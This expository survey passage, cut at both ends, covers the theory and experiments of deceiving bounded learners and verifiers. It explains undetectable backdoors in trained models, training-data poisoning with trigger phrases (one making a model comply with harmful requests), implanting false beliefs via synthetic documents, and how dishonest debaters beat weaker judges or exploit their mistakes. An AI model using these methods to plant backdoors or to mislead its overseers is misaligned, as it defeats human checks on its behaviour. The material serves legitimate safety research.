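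With three variables, the game lasts four rounds. After three rounds of setting variables, the learner's score for Done is −3. The learner also has an action for each variable, which scores −4 if the deceiver has set that variable exactly once and at least −2 if it has set it more than once. Its action for each clause scores −4 or less if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. To give Done the highest score, the deceiver therefore has to solve the puzzle by setting every variable once and satisfying every clause, even though the learner only has to add up numbers.

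A plan that misses the jackpot is worth only a small fraction of one that wins it, so guaranteeing even a fixed fraction of the best payoff is also NP-hard. The deceiver's own computational limits thus protect a very simple target, which reverses the usual asymmetry.

This protection is unreliable because it concerns the hardest games, and a deceiver can do real damage without coming near the best possible plan. Ahmadi and colleagues' proof also needs very large payoffs, and they leave open whether zero-sum games with small whole-number payoffs are as hard. For general-sum games, *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) removes the need for large payoffs. It proves that even with payoffs between −1 and 1, no efficient method can guarantee a plan whose payoff per round is within a certain fixed amount of the best plan's, unless all NP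 problems have efficient solutions. The result covers every deterministic *mean-based* learner, including ERM. A mean-based learner rarely plays an action whose accumulated score has fallen far behind another's.

Planning is much easier when the deceiver has few actions. Because the learner ignores the order of past actions, the deceiver needs to store only the best total payoff for each combination of action counts. With two actions and 100 rounds, there are 5,150 combinations, compared with about 10³⁰ possible sequences. The work grows as the number of rounds raised to the power of the number of actions, so it soon becomes impractical in larger games.

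A learner with a short memory is also easier to plan against. If it remembers m rounds and the deceiver's payoffs are never negative, the deceiver can earn at least half of the best possible total by dividing the game into blocks of m rounds. Under the optimal plan, either the odd or the even blocks yield at least half of the total. The deceiver can use the other blocks to fill the learner's memory with a misleading record, then profit from it in the block that follows, as the pool shark does.

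The deceiver does not need to know the learner's exact rule. If it knows a short list of candidates, it can try the best plan against each one and increasingly favour whichever gives the highest payoff. Under some further assumptions, including an action that lets the deceiver wipe the learner's memory, this approach still gets about half of the maximum payoff in a long game.

### Learning rules that leave no bonus

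In the matching game, the ERM learner lost 51 points, although it would have lost nothing by always playing c. A learner's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, against the same moves by the opponent. A *no-regret* rule guarantees that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero against any opponent.

*Multiplicative weights* is a popular rule with this guarantee. It picks each action with probability proportional to e^(η × score), where the learning rate η controls how strongly it reacts to scores. A small lead in the scores then shifts the probabilities only slightly. With η at 0.1, the alternation that earned 51 points against ERM earns about 3.3 against multiplicative weights.

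In zero-sum games, a no-regret rule limits the deceiver's gain per round to an amount that shrinks towards zero, but the deceiver can still gain something. According to *No Coin Left Behind* (2026), an opponent that knows the rule can force a total loss on the order of 1/η or ηT, whichever is larger, where η is the learning rate and T is the number of rounds. The learner does best by choosing η so that the two terms are about equal. Its total loss then grows with the square root of T, so it loses about twice as much in a game four times as long.

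General-sum games are more dangerous because the deceiver can profit without causing the learner much regret. In the following game, the deceiver again earns nothing from the best strategy it could announce.

| Deceiver's action | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Suppose the deceiver faces a learner using ERM and plays top for 50 rounds, then bottom for 50. In the first half, the learner plays left and neither side earns much. After the switch, the score for left falls from 5, and within six rounds right has the highest score. Middle would now be the learner's best reply, but its score has fallen to −50 and takes the rest of the game to recover. The learner therefore plays right for the last 44 rounds, and the deceiver earns 44 points.

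The learner finishes with −1, and no single action would have earned more than 0, so its regret is only 1. In long games, the same kind of plan can work against multiplicative weights because that rule also favours actions with high accumulated scores. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) notes that many standard no-regret rules have this weakness.

A stronger standard, *swap regret*, detects this mistake. For each action the learner played, it measures how much more another action would have earned in those same rounds, then adds up these amounts. In the example, playing middle instead of right would have earned 44 more points. A rule that keeps average swap regret close to zero would have to correct this.

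Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that an opponent of a learner with almost no swap regret cannot earn noticeably more per round than its Stackelberg value, which is the most it could earn by announcing its strategy in advance. Across the rounds in which the learner played a particular action, the opponent played some mixture of its own actions. The learner's action was close to the best reply to that mixture, because otherwise the learner would have had more swap regret. The opponent could therefore have earned about as much in those rounds by announcing the mixture, and the same holds for each of the learner's other actions.

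The condition is also necessary. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, showed that if a learner's rule does not keep swap regret low, some game gives an opponent a bonus that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. (A learner with only two actions needs no more than an ordinary no-regret rule, because swapping one action for the other is the same as always playing the other.)

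*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that this protection can take a very long time to arrive, and that games with private information need stronger conditions. It also doesn't stop an opponent from gaining through an announced strategy, and that alone can harm the learner.

The protection that low swap regret provides can also fail when several learners face one deceiver. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a marketplace owner who watches sellers' competing pricing programs and adjusts the marketplace's rules for its own profit. Even if every program has almost no swap regret, the owner may gain by varying its strategy, because each program's guarantee covers rounds grouped by that program's own action, while the owner's profit depends on the combination of all the programs'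 actions. Collina and colleagues designed learning rules that restore the protection if every seller adopts them, but the programs must compute an equilibrium among themselves in every round. They prove that no efficient alternative exists for games in general, under a standard assumption about how hard equilibria are to compute.

### Using a learner's own experiments against it

Choosing at random is part of what makes multiplicative weights hard to exploit. Randomness also helps a learner that sees only the loss from the action it took, which researchers call *bandit* feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Such a learner can experiment by adding a small random push to its action. If pushes in one direction tend to come with lower losses, it moves that way. Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026), in *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, show what happens when information about these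 pushes leaks.

The deceiver receives a noisy signal that is correlated with the learner's current push, and shifts its own action to match. The learner's cost now changes for two reasons, but it attributes the whole change to its own push. On average, it estimates

(effect of its own action) + s × (effect of the deceiver's action)

where s combines how informative the leak is with how strongly the deceiver responds to it. Suppose that raising its own action by one unit would lower the learner's cost by 2, while raising the deceiver's would increase that cost by 3. If s is 0.8, the learner estimates −2 + 0.8 × 3 = 0.4. It concludes that raising its action is harmful and moves the wrong way.

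Shrinking the pushes doesn't remove this error, so the learner still settles at the wrong place. Tang and colleagues simulated two players sharing two resources, in which the deceiver intercepted a noisy signal 75% of the time. The learner's total demand fell from 2.67 to 1.92, and the deceiver's cost fell by about 1.15. At these values, the learner's cost rises by nearly 0.8. The deception relied only on the learner continuing to assume that nobody else's actions depended on its experiments, and the deceiver never altered the costs that the learner observed.

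The deception fails if the deceiver's action has no effect on the learner's cost at the original equilibrium, but a learner can hardly count on that. Breaking the correlation is more reliable. In the simulations, the learner returned to the normal outcome if it drew a new push after the leak or secretly reversed the push half the time. Delaying the deceiver's signal by one round also worked. These defences take little effort, but Tang and colleagues tested them only in this small game and against a deceiver that did not adapt to them.

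### Working out an opponent's program by watching it

Most of these deceivers know a great deal about how their target learns. The adversary that beat KataGo could query its target's network as often as it liked, but a deceiver can often only observe its target's behaviour. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio et al., 2026) tested how much language models can infer from behaviour alone. It used 75 game-playing programs, all written by language models, for five games including poker and a contest between robot tanks. A model watched a hidden program play against various opponents and then tried to write a program that behaved the same way. It had five rounds to revise its attempt, and in each round it could also write up to five opponents to draw informative moves from the hidden program.

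The score measured how much closer the model's program came to the hidden program than a simple starting program did. In poker, for example, betting 90 chips instead of 100 counted as a much smaller error than folding. The twelve models in the main comparison closed 34% to 72% of the initial distance, and GPT-5 closed the most. A newer model, GPT-5.5, reached 83% with different software and more reasoning.

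The models could do most of this by watching alone. Designing opponents mainly helped the stronger models. GPT-5 wrote an opponent that avoided danger to survive longer and see the hidden program in more situations, whereas GPT-5.4-mini often submitted one that did nothing.

Rahmani and colleagues then asked five models to write programs that would beat 20 of the hidden ones. Each model worked under three conditions: with only the rules of the game, with a reconstruction of its opponent's program, or with the real program. On average, all five won more often with the reconstruction than with the rules alone, and most often with the real program. GPT-5's results were nearly the same under all three conditions. Seeing the real program gave it a large advantage at first, but this faded over the five rounds as it found good strategies without that help. DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast barely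 improved without help, so their advantage from having it lasted.

Knowledge of an opponent can therefore make up for some lack of ability, mainly by supplying what a stronger player would discover through play. The best evidence for this is the results over successive rounds. Rahmani and colleagues also report that models gained more against targets they had struggled to beat without help. That correlation is weaker evidence. They calculated each gain by subtracting the win rate without help, so a rate that was low by chance would inflate the gain.

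The hidden programs never changed and did nothing to hide how they worked, and the contests used the ones that the models had reconstructed best. An opponent that adapted or bluffed would be harder to copy, and a model that relied on an outdated copy could be misled. Weaker models would gain the most from being told an opponent's program, but they also tended to be worse at working it out themselves.

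## Claims and programs that are too hard to check

Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 with pencil and paper. Finding the two primes whose product is 8,051 takes longer, and the difference grows rapidly with the size of the numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from their product in a reasonable time.

Someone who sees only the product of two large primes has all the relevant data, because only one pair of primes gives that number. Suppose the person who chose the primes offers this observer a bet on whether the smaller one ends in 3. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so an observer who cannot factor the product has no practical way to improve on an estimate of 25%. The person offering the bet knows the answer without needing a faster computer, because they started with the primes, multiplied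 them and kept them secret. A deceiver can use the same kind of advantage to hide something in a program or an argument.

### A backdoor that no affordable test can find

Suppose a bank pays a company to train a program that approves or rejects loan applications. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to explain its proof that the company can hide a *backdoor* in the program. The backdoor lets anyone with a secret key get whatever decision they want by slightly altering an application, for example by changing the last digits of the amount requested. The company could then sell approvals. Someone who lacks the key and has limited computing power can do barely better than guess whether the program was honestly trained.

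The theorem's scope depends on what the bank can see. With *query access*, the bank can submit applications and read the decisions but cannot look inside the program. The company can then put a backdoor in any model, provided secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Finding even one application on which the altered program and the original disagree would mean forging a signature. Even someone who has seen several doctored applications cannot produce a new one.

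With *full access*, the bank also receives the training data and every number inside the program. Hiding a backdoor is then much harder, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the company can do it with two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and a neural network with a single hidden layer. They leave open whether it is possible with other kinds. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. To detect this, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve in practice. For random Fourier features, the problem concerns short vectors in *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the neural network, the task is to find a hidden group of points that are all connected to each other in a large random network.

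If these unproven assumptions hold, careful reasoning does not help the bank tell whether the program has a backdoor. Every test the bank has the computing power to run is about as likely to give a particular result with a backdoor as without one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the posterior stays close to the prior. A bank that thinks 5% of such companies cheat should still put the chance of a backdoor at about 5% after the program passes every test. The company deceives the bank only if the bank treats a clean result as evidence that there is no backdoor.

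The theorem also limits what anyone can certify about a program's robustness, meaning that small changes to an input never flip its answer. If a training method produced robust programs and somebody could plant an undetectable backdoor in them, the backdoored programs would look just as robust, although every input would have a small change that flips the answer.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the full-access result to neural networks trained by any method, as long as the company *obfuscates* the network before delivery. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its code is very hard to understand. A company might legitimately do this to protect trade secrets. The proof needs a strong form of obfuscation, which cryptographers know how to build only under further assumptions,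 and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. As a precaution, the bank could refuse obfuscated programs, but a company with real secrets to protect might then refuse to sell.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a bank might be able to remove a backdoor it cannot detect, just as people wash their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

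Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, giving the remainder after division by n. The program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, and the user doesn't know which. To add 3 and 4 modulo 10, the user picks a random number, such as 9. The program calculates 3 + 9 = 2 and 4 − 9 = 5, and then 2 + 5 = 7. The random number cancels out, so the user gets the answer to 3 + 4 without asking for it directly. All three steps are right about 61% of the time. If n is large and the user repeats this with 101 random numbers, the majority answer is right about 99% of the time.

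A similar trick can work on a trained model. Suppose the correct risk score for a loan is a weighted sum of the applicant's details. One applicant's score then equals the sum of the scores of two imaginary applicants whose details add up to hers. The bank can randomly choose two such applicants who each look ordinary, and add the program's scores for them. The company can corrupt the answer for an application of its choice, but it cannot corrupt the answers for many ordinary applications without lowering the accuracy the bank measures.

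This defence requires no assumptions about the program, but the 2024 proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues rely on a strong assumption about the correct answers, which must lie close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. They also show that no such defence can work for every possible pattern of data. People usually buy a large neural network because the correct answers do not follow a simple formula, so the proofs do not yet cover the cases that matter most. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

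The 2022 paper describes problems with other remedies. The bank could train the program a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but a backdoor built from digital signatures can survive this. The bank could also add random noise to each application before the program reads it, which works if the noise is larger than the secret alteration. But a company that knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs a larger alteration, and adding enough noise to defeat that backdoor may make the program useless.

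The bank could also demand a proof that the company carried out the agreed training correctly. With existing methods, an efficient verifier can accept honest work and reject cheating with high probability. To block the full-access backdoors, the bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or make sure they were random. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training, and the approach is much harder to apply when the bank also relies on the company's expertise to design the training.

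### How a weak verifier can catch a lie

Proofs of this kind grew out of *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a prover whose computing power may be unlimited. Choosing the questions at random protects the verifier, because the prover cannot predict them.

Let f(x, y) = x + y + xy, and suppose a prover claims that the values of f add up to 6 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The true total is 0 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. The verifier could add up the four values itself, but suppose it calculates f only once.

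The verifier first asks for a formula in x that gives the total over both values of y. The correct formula is 3x + 1, which gives 1 for x = 0 and 4 for x = 1, adding up to 5. A lying prover needs a formula whose values add up to 6, so it sends 4x + 1. The verifier then picks a random number for x, such as 7. The false formula gives 29 and the correct one gives 22, so the prover has to defend the claim that f(7, 0) + f(7, 1) = 29. The verifier asks for a formula for f(7, y), and the prover sends 7 + 15y instead of the correct 7 + 8y. The verifier picks a random y, such as 5, for which the prover's formula gives 82. It then calculates f(7, 5) itself, gets 47, and rejects the claim.

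Two different straight lines cross at most once, so in each round at most one number would let the prover's lie go undetected. If the verifier chooses from 1,000 numbers each time, the lie goes undetected over the two rounds at most 0.2% of the time. Unlimited computing power does not improve the prover's chances, because the prover has to send each formula before learning the next random number. With 30 variables instead of two, the sum would have more than a billion terms, but the verifier would need only 30 rounds. The theorem IP = PSPACE extends the method to every question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

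The method works because a prover that misstates the total by even 1 has to send a formula that is wrong almost everywhere, so a random check will probably expose it. But the verifier needs a formula that it can evaluate at values such as 7, which have no meaning in the original yes-or-no question. No such formula is available for a person's judgement of whether an essay is misleading.

### Arguments with one wrong step

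In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* as a way to check answers that require human judgement. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a less capable judge, who may be a person or another model, decides between them. The judge doesn't have to understand everything, because the debaters narrow the dispute to a point the judge can settle.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a change to a large program. One system writes the change, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it. The second objects to one step, which depends on a library of shared code, and the dispute ends up being about which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the program.

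Irving and colleagues proved that an honest debater can always win in this way if both debaters have unlimited computing power, which real debaters lack. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested the idea on physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. They found remedies for several kinds of evasion. For example, a debater might use an ambiguous word and decide later what it meant. To prevent this, they proposed saving a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement and letting the opponent question the copy, which does not know how the debate continued. They had no remedy for what they called *obfuscated arguments*, long arguments with a fatal error that neither debater can find.

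Formal logic provides an exact example. To defend a false claim F, a dishonest debater picks a statement A that nobody in the debate can settle. It then claims that A is true, and that if A is true, F is true. The first claim is wrong if A is false and the second is wrong if A is true, so exactly one of them is wrong, but nobody in the debate knows which. (In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, so the second claim is true when A is false.) The debater can split each claim in two again by a similar method, and after ten rounds the argument has 1,024 steps, of which one is wrong.

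If an argument has 1,000 steps and one error, checking one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error, and the judge has to check 500 steps for an even chance. A step that passes is almost no evidence that the whole argument is sound. If the judge initially thinks there is a 50% chance of an error, one step that passes lowers that probability by less than 0.03 percentage points.

The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to show where the argument fails. Suppose the question is whether a large number has any prime factors smaller than itself. An efficient test shows that it does, without revealing the factors. The dishonest debater claims that there are no factors below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be wrong, but saying which one would be a step towards factoring the number. Splitting the range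 again leads to the same difficulty.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard and that failing to find the factor therefore means little. They were more concerned about the physics arguments, because the dishonest ones looked much like the honest ones. Honest arguments could also be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments and found that the judge would often need at least 99% confidence about a single step to favour the right side, which they considered unreasonable to expect.

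The dishonest debater has an advantage because building a flawed argument takes much less computation than finding the flaw. It does not need more knowledge or computing power than its opponent, since it doesn't know where the error is either.

One response is to require debaters to write out their whole argument in a form that a person could check. *Doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2023, takes this approach. In it, an honest debater needs only a modest amount of computation to win, even against an opponent with exponentially more. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system's own reasoning was short.

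### Paying one debater to find the other's mistakes

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025, lets the debaters examine only part of a long argument and does not require the honest side to find an error. The prover, Alice, makes a claim and defends it. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely claims are to be true.

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. The more probable Bob considers her answer, the more Alice earns on average.
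2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what it would imply for the claim above. If Bob had called that claim 70% likely but his new probabilities imply 40%, Alice gains on average if she said "too high" and loses if she said "too low".
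5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process with that subclaim and larger rewards.
6. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this decision takes the place of the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten subclaims, and neither of them can tell which one is wrong. Bob can say that the main claim is false, that exactly one subclaim is wrong, and that each subclaim is therefore 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks one, says that 90% is too low and sends it to the judge, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so her average gain is zero. She can come out ahead on average only if she can estimate which subclaims are true more accurately than Bob did, and Bob wins if neither of them can find the flaw.

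This would be unfair to an honest Alice if Bob could cast doubt on any correct argument by doubting each part a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that she can find a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. For example, suppose that 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion therefore has at most about a 4% chance of being wrong, so ρ is about 4. An argument with ten subclaims that must all be true has a ρ of 10.

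Under the guarantee, Alice can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d + 1), where d is the depth of the recursion, if she knows the answers to all her subclaims and her argument is stable. This holds even if Bob has unlimited computing power. If she answers some questions wrongly, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to about 1/ρ^(d + 1) multiplied by the share of questions she gets right. Bob needs somewhat more computing power than Alice for this, but he does not need to solve her subclaims. Alice therefore earns the most by answering correctly.

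The second part holds even if her argument is unstable. The protocol may reject a correct argument that depends delicately on every step, but it does not reward a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable when people judge the evidence imprecisely, and suggest that computers could check mathematical proofs separately.

"Somewhat more computing power" can still be a great deal, because the bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about a billion when q is 10, so the splits have to be small. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy using the true answers, so it shows that a suitable strategy exists but not that training will find it. The theorem first relied on an incorrect definition of stability, which the July 2026 revision corrects.

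*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol that handles the same class of problems. Alice states which of her subclaims are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them, and she loses immediately if the sensitivity is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation. The debate moves to that subclaim, and the process repeats until they reach one that a person can judge.

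Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a statement when most do not. She must have misdescribed at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of them at random would reveal an error at least a quarter of the time. If she claims that exactly 50 papers support it, she may have misdescribed only one, and a random check might find it only 2% of the time. The limit on sensitivity rules out this second argument, and would also rule out an argument with 1,000 essential steps.

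With a sensitivity limit of 4 and three levels of subclaims, each debate has at least a 1/4³, or 1 in 64, chance of exposing a false answer. Repeating the debate about 290 times raises this chance to 99%, with each repetition needing one human judgement. Checking every claim at the bottom of the argument would take 99³ judgements, or nearly a million.

The earlier guarantee held on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways. The new guarantee holds for each question, and each debater's best strategy is to be honest and follow the rules, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses the judge only by asking questions can need substantially fewer human judgements. Interactive proofs avoid this limit because the verifier has a formula to work with, but Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could do the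 same with human judgement. Both debate protocols also assume that the person judges the last claim correctly, so a dishonest debater could still win by steering the debate towards claims that people tend to misjudge.

### What happens with real judges

Experiments with language models use much looser rules than these protocols. Early experiments often found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but helped less or not at all when the judge had the same information. This suggests that the debaters were mainly supplying missing facts, which does not help a judge who has the facts but cannot work out what they imply.

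*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied judges that could see everything. A stronger model, the proposer, answered a problem and argued for its answer. Another copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The paper compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears only from the proposer. It measured the judges' performance using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

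| Debaters | Judge | Problems | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
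| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance. In the other three pairings, judges endorsed wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection as just another opinion. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

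Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The experiment is also weak evidence about deception, because no debater had to defend an answer it considered wrong. It mainly shows that a critic can help a judge catch honest mistakes.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned a false statement to one of two debaters, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They debated little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate. The human experiments produced 507 decisions, and each person judged only one debate.

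Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead, who might be defending either statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Groups using weighted votes improved from 45.8% to 65.3%. These gains are real, but a single judge who has heard both sides still does only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

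Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The models started near 85% and had less room to improve than people, who started at 41%, so these figures do not show that people are better judges. Adding more model judges did not reliably help. In panels of copies of one model, a lone correct judge gave up its answer more often than a lone incorrect judge corrected its answer. The pattern was reversed in panels of different models.

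None of these debaters had trained against their judge. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work in which debaters trained with a weaker model as judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. KataGo was exploited in a similar way, by an attacker that also trained against a fixed target.

### Betting against a bounded reasoner

A judge who cannot check a claim still has to decide how likely it is to be true. Standard probability theory doesn't help much with mathematical claims, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1, however hard the proof is to find. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a standard for assigning probabilities to such claims that a reasoner with limited computing power can meet.

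The reasoner behaves like a betting market. Each day it sets prices for contracts on mathematical claims, and each contract pays a dollar if the claim turns out to be provable. The prices are the reasoner's probabilities, so a price of 25 cents means 25%. Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm for setting prices that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if the time it needs each day grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far.

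The algorithm simulates a growing collection of trading strategies and sets prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing. The prices therefore come to reflect any pattern that an efficient trader could keep profiting from. For example, one claim might be that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit is too far along for anyone to calculate in time. If no efficient method can predict such digits, the price of these claims settles near 10 cents, the best estimate for a reasoner that cannot do the calculation.

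This protection is limited. An efficient trader may still win a large amount before the prices adjust, and the theory puts no useful limit on how long that takes. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. Most importantly for a target of deception, the guarantee does not cover traders with more computing power. A trader that could calculate the digits of π in advance would buy only the contracts on true claims, at about 10 cents each. It could collect a dollar on each contract once the claim was proved, and repeat this for as long as the market stayed open.

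## False facts in training data and prompts

A language model learns most of what it knows by predicting human-written text. It has no direct experience of the world, so it can check a statement only against other statements. Someone who knows which statements are false can deceive the model by putting them in its training text, or in the *prompt* it reads before answering, without having more computing power than the model. An attacker needs very few documents to plant a fixed response but more to plant a false belief, and whether that belief lasts depends largely on how plausible it was to begin with.

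### A few hundred documents among millions

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of this text, which for a large model would be an impractical number of documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set.

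Each poisoned document started with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. If the attack works, the model writes normally until the trigger appears in its prompt, then produces gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 for every model size, even though those 250 supplied only 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

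Souly and colleagues got similar results with triggers that caused other responses. One trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Another made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They planted this one by *finetuning*, which means training an already trained model further. In that experiment, the attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

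None of these responses is a belief, because gibberish is neither true nor false, and a model that switches to German has not accepted a false claim. The people who use a poisoned model may still be wrong about what it will do, like the bank that buys a loan program with a hidden backdoor.

This difference may help explain why so few documents are enough. If the trigger phrase appears nowhere else, every example the model sees of what follows it is gibberish, and adding clean documents adds no counterexamples. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text. A false claim about gravity is contradicted by all the true documents on the subject, so the figure of 250 does not carry over to false facts.

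The result held steady from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, which is a good reason to test larger models, but nobody has shown that it holds for the most advanced models, which are many times larger. The pretraining experiments also stopped before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and that training might remove the trigger. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the switch to German, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. Souly and colleagues say that they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

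### Documents from an invented world

In *synthetic document finetuning*, researchers try to change what a model believes by generating thousands of texts that treat a false claim as true and training the model on them. Safety researchers want such methods partly to study how a model behaves when it believes, for example, that nobody is testing it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the method to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, the researchers started with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, including background, supporting evidence and consequences. A language model then proposed kinds of document, such as textbooks and news articles, generated ideas for each kind, wrote the documents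 and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and cost about $80 per claim. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages because models trained only on the synthetic documents kept bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

A model can repeat a claim without relying on it, so the researchers also looked for signs that the model treated the claim as true. They gave it tasks where the claim was relevant but not mentioned, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintenance, which depends on how hot their ovens run. They also challenged the model by saying it had just learned something false, asking it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and having another model argue with it for four turns. Finally, they used a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to separate true statements from false ones using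 the model's internal activity, and checked whether it classified the implanted claim as true.

They compared the method with two others. Editing the parameters that seem to store a fact worked poorly on almost every test. A persuasive prompt changed the model's answers and even its indirect reasoning, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Synthetic documents produced beliefs that did well on all these tests, unless the claim was absurd.

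### Which claims took hold

The 24 claims came in four kinds. Some were about events after the end of the model's training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others gave a false account of earlier events that the model had already read about. The third kind were technical falsehoods that sound reasonable, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The "egregious" claims, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, contradicted basic knowledge.

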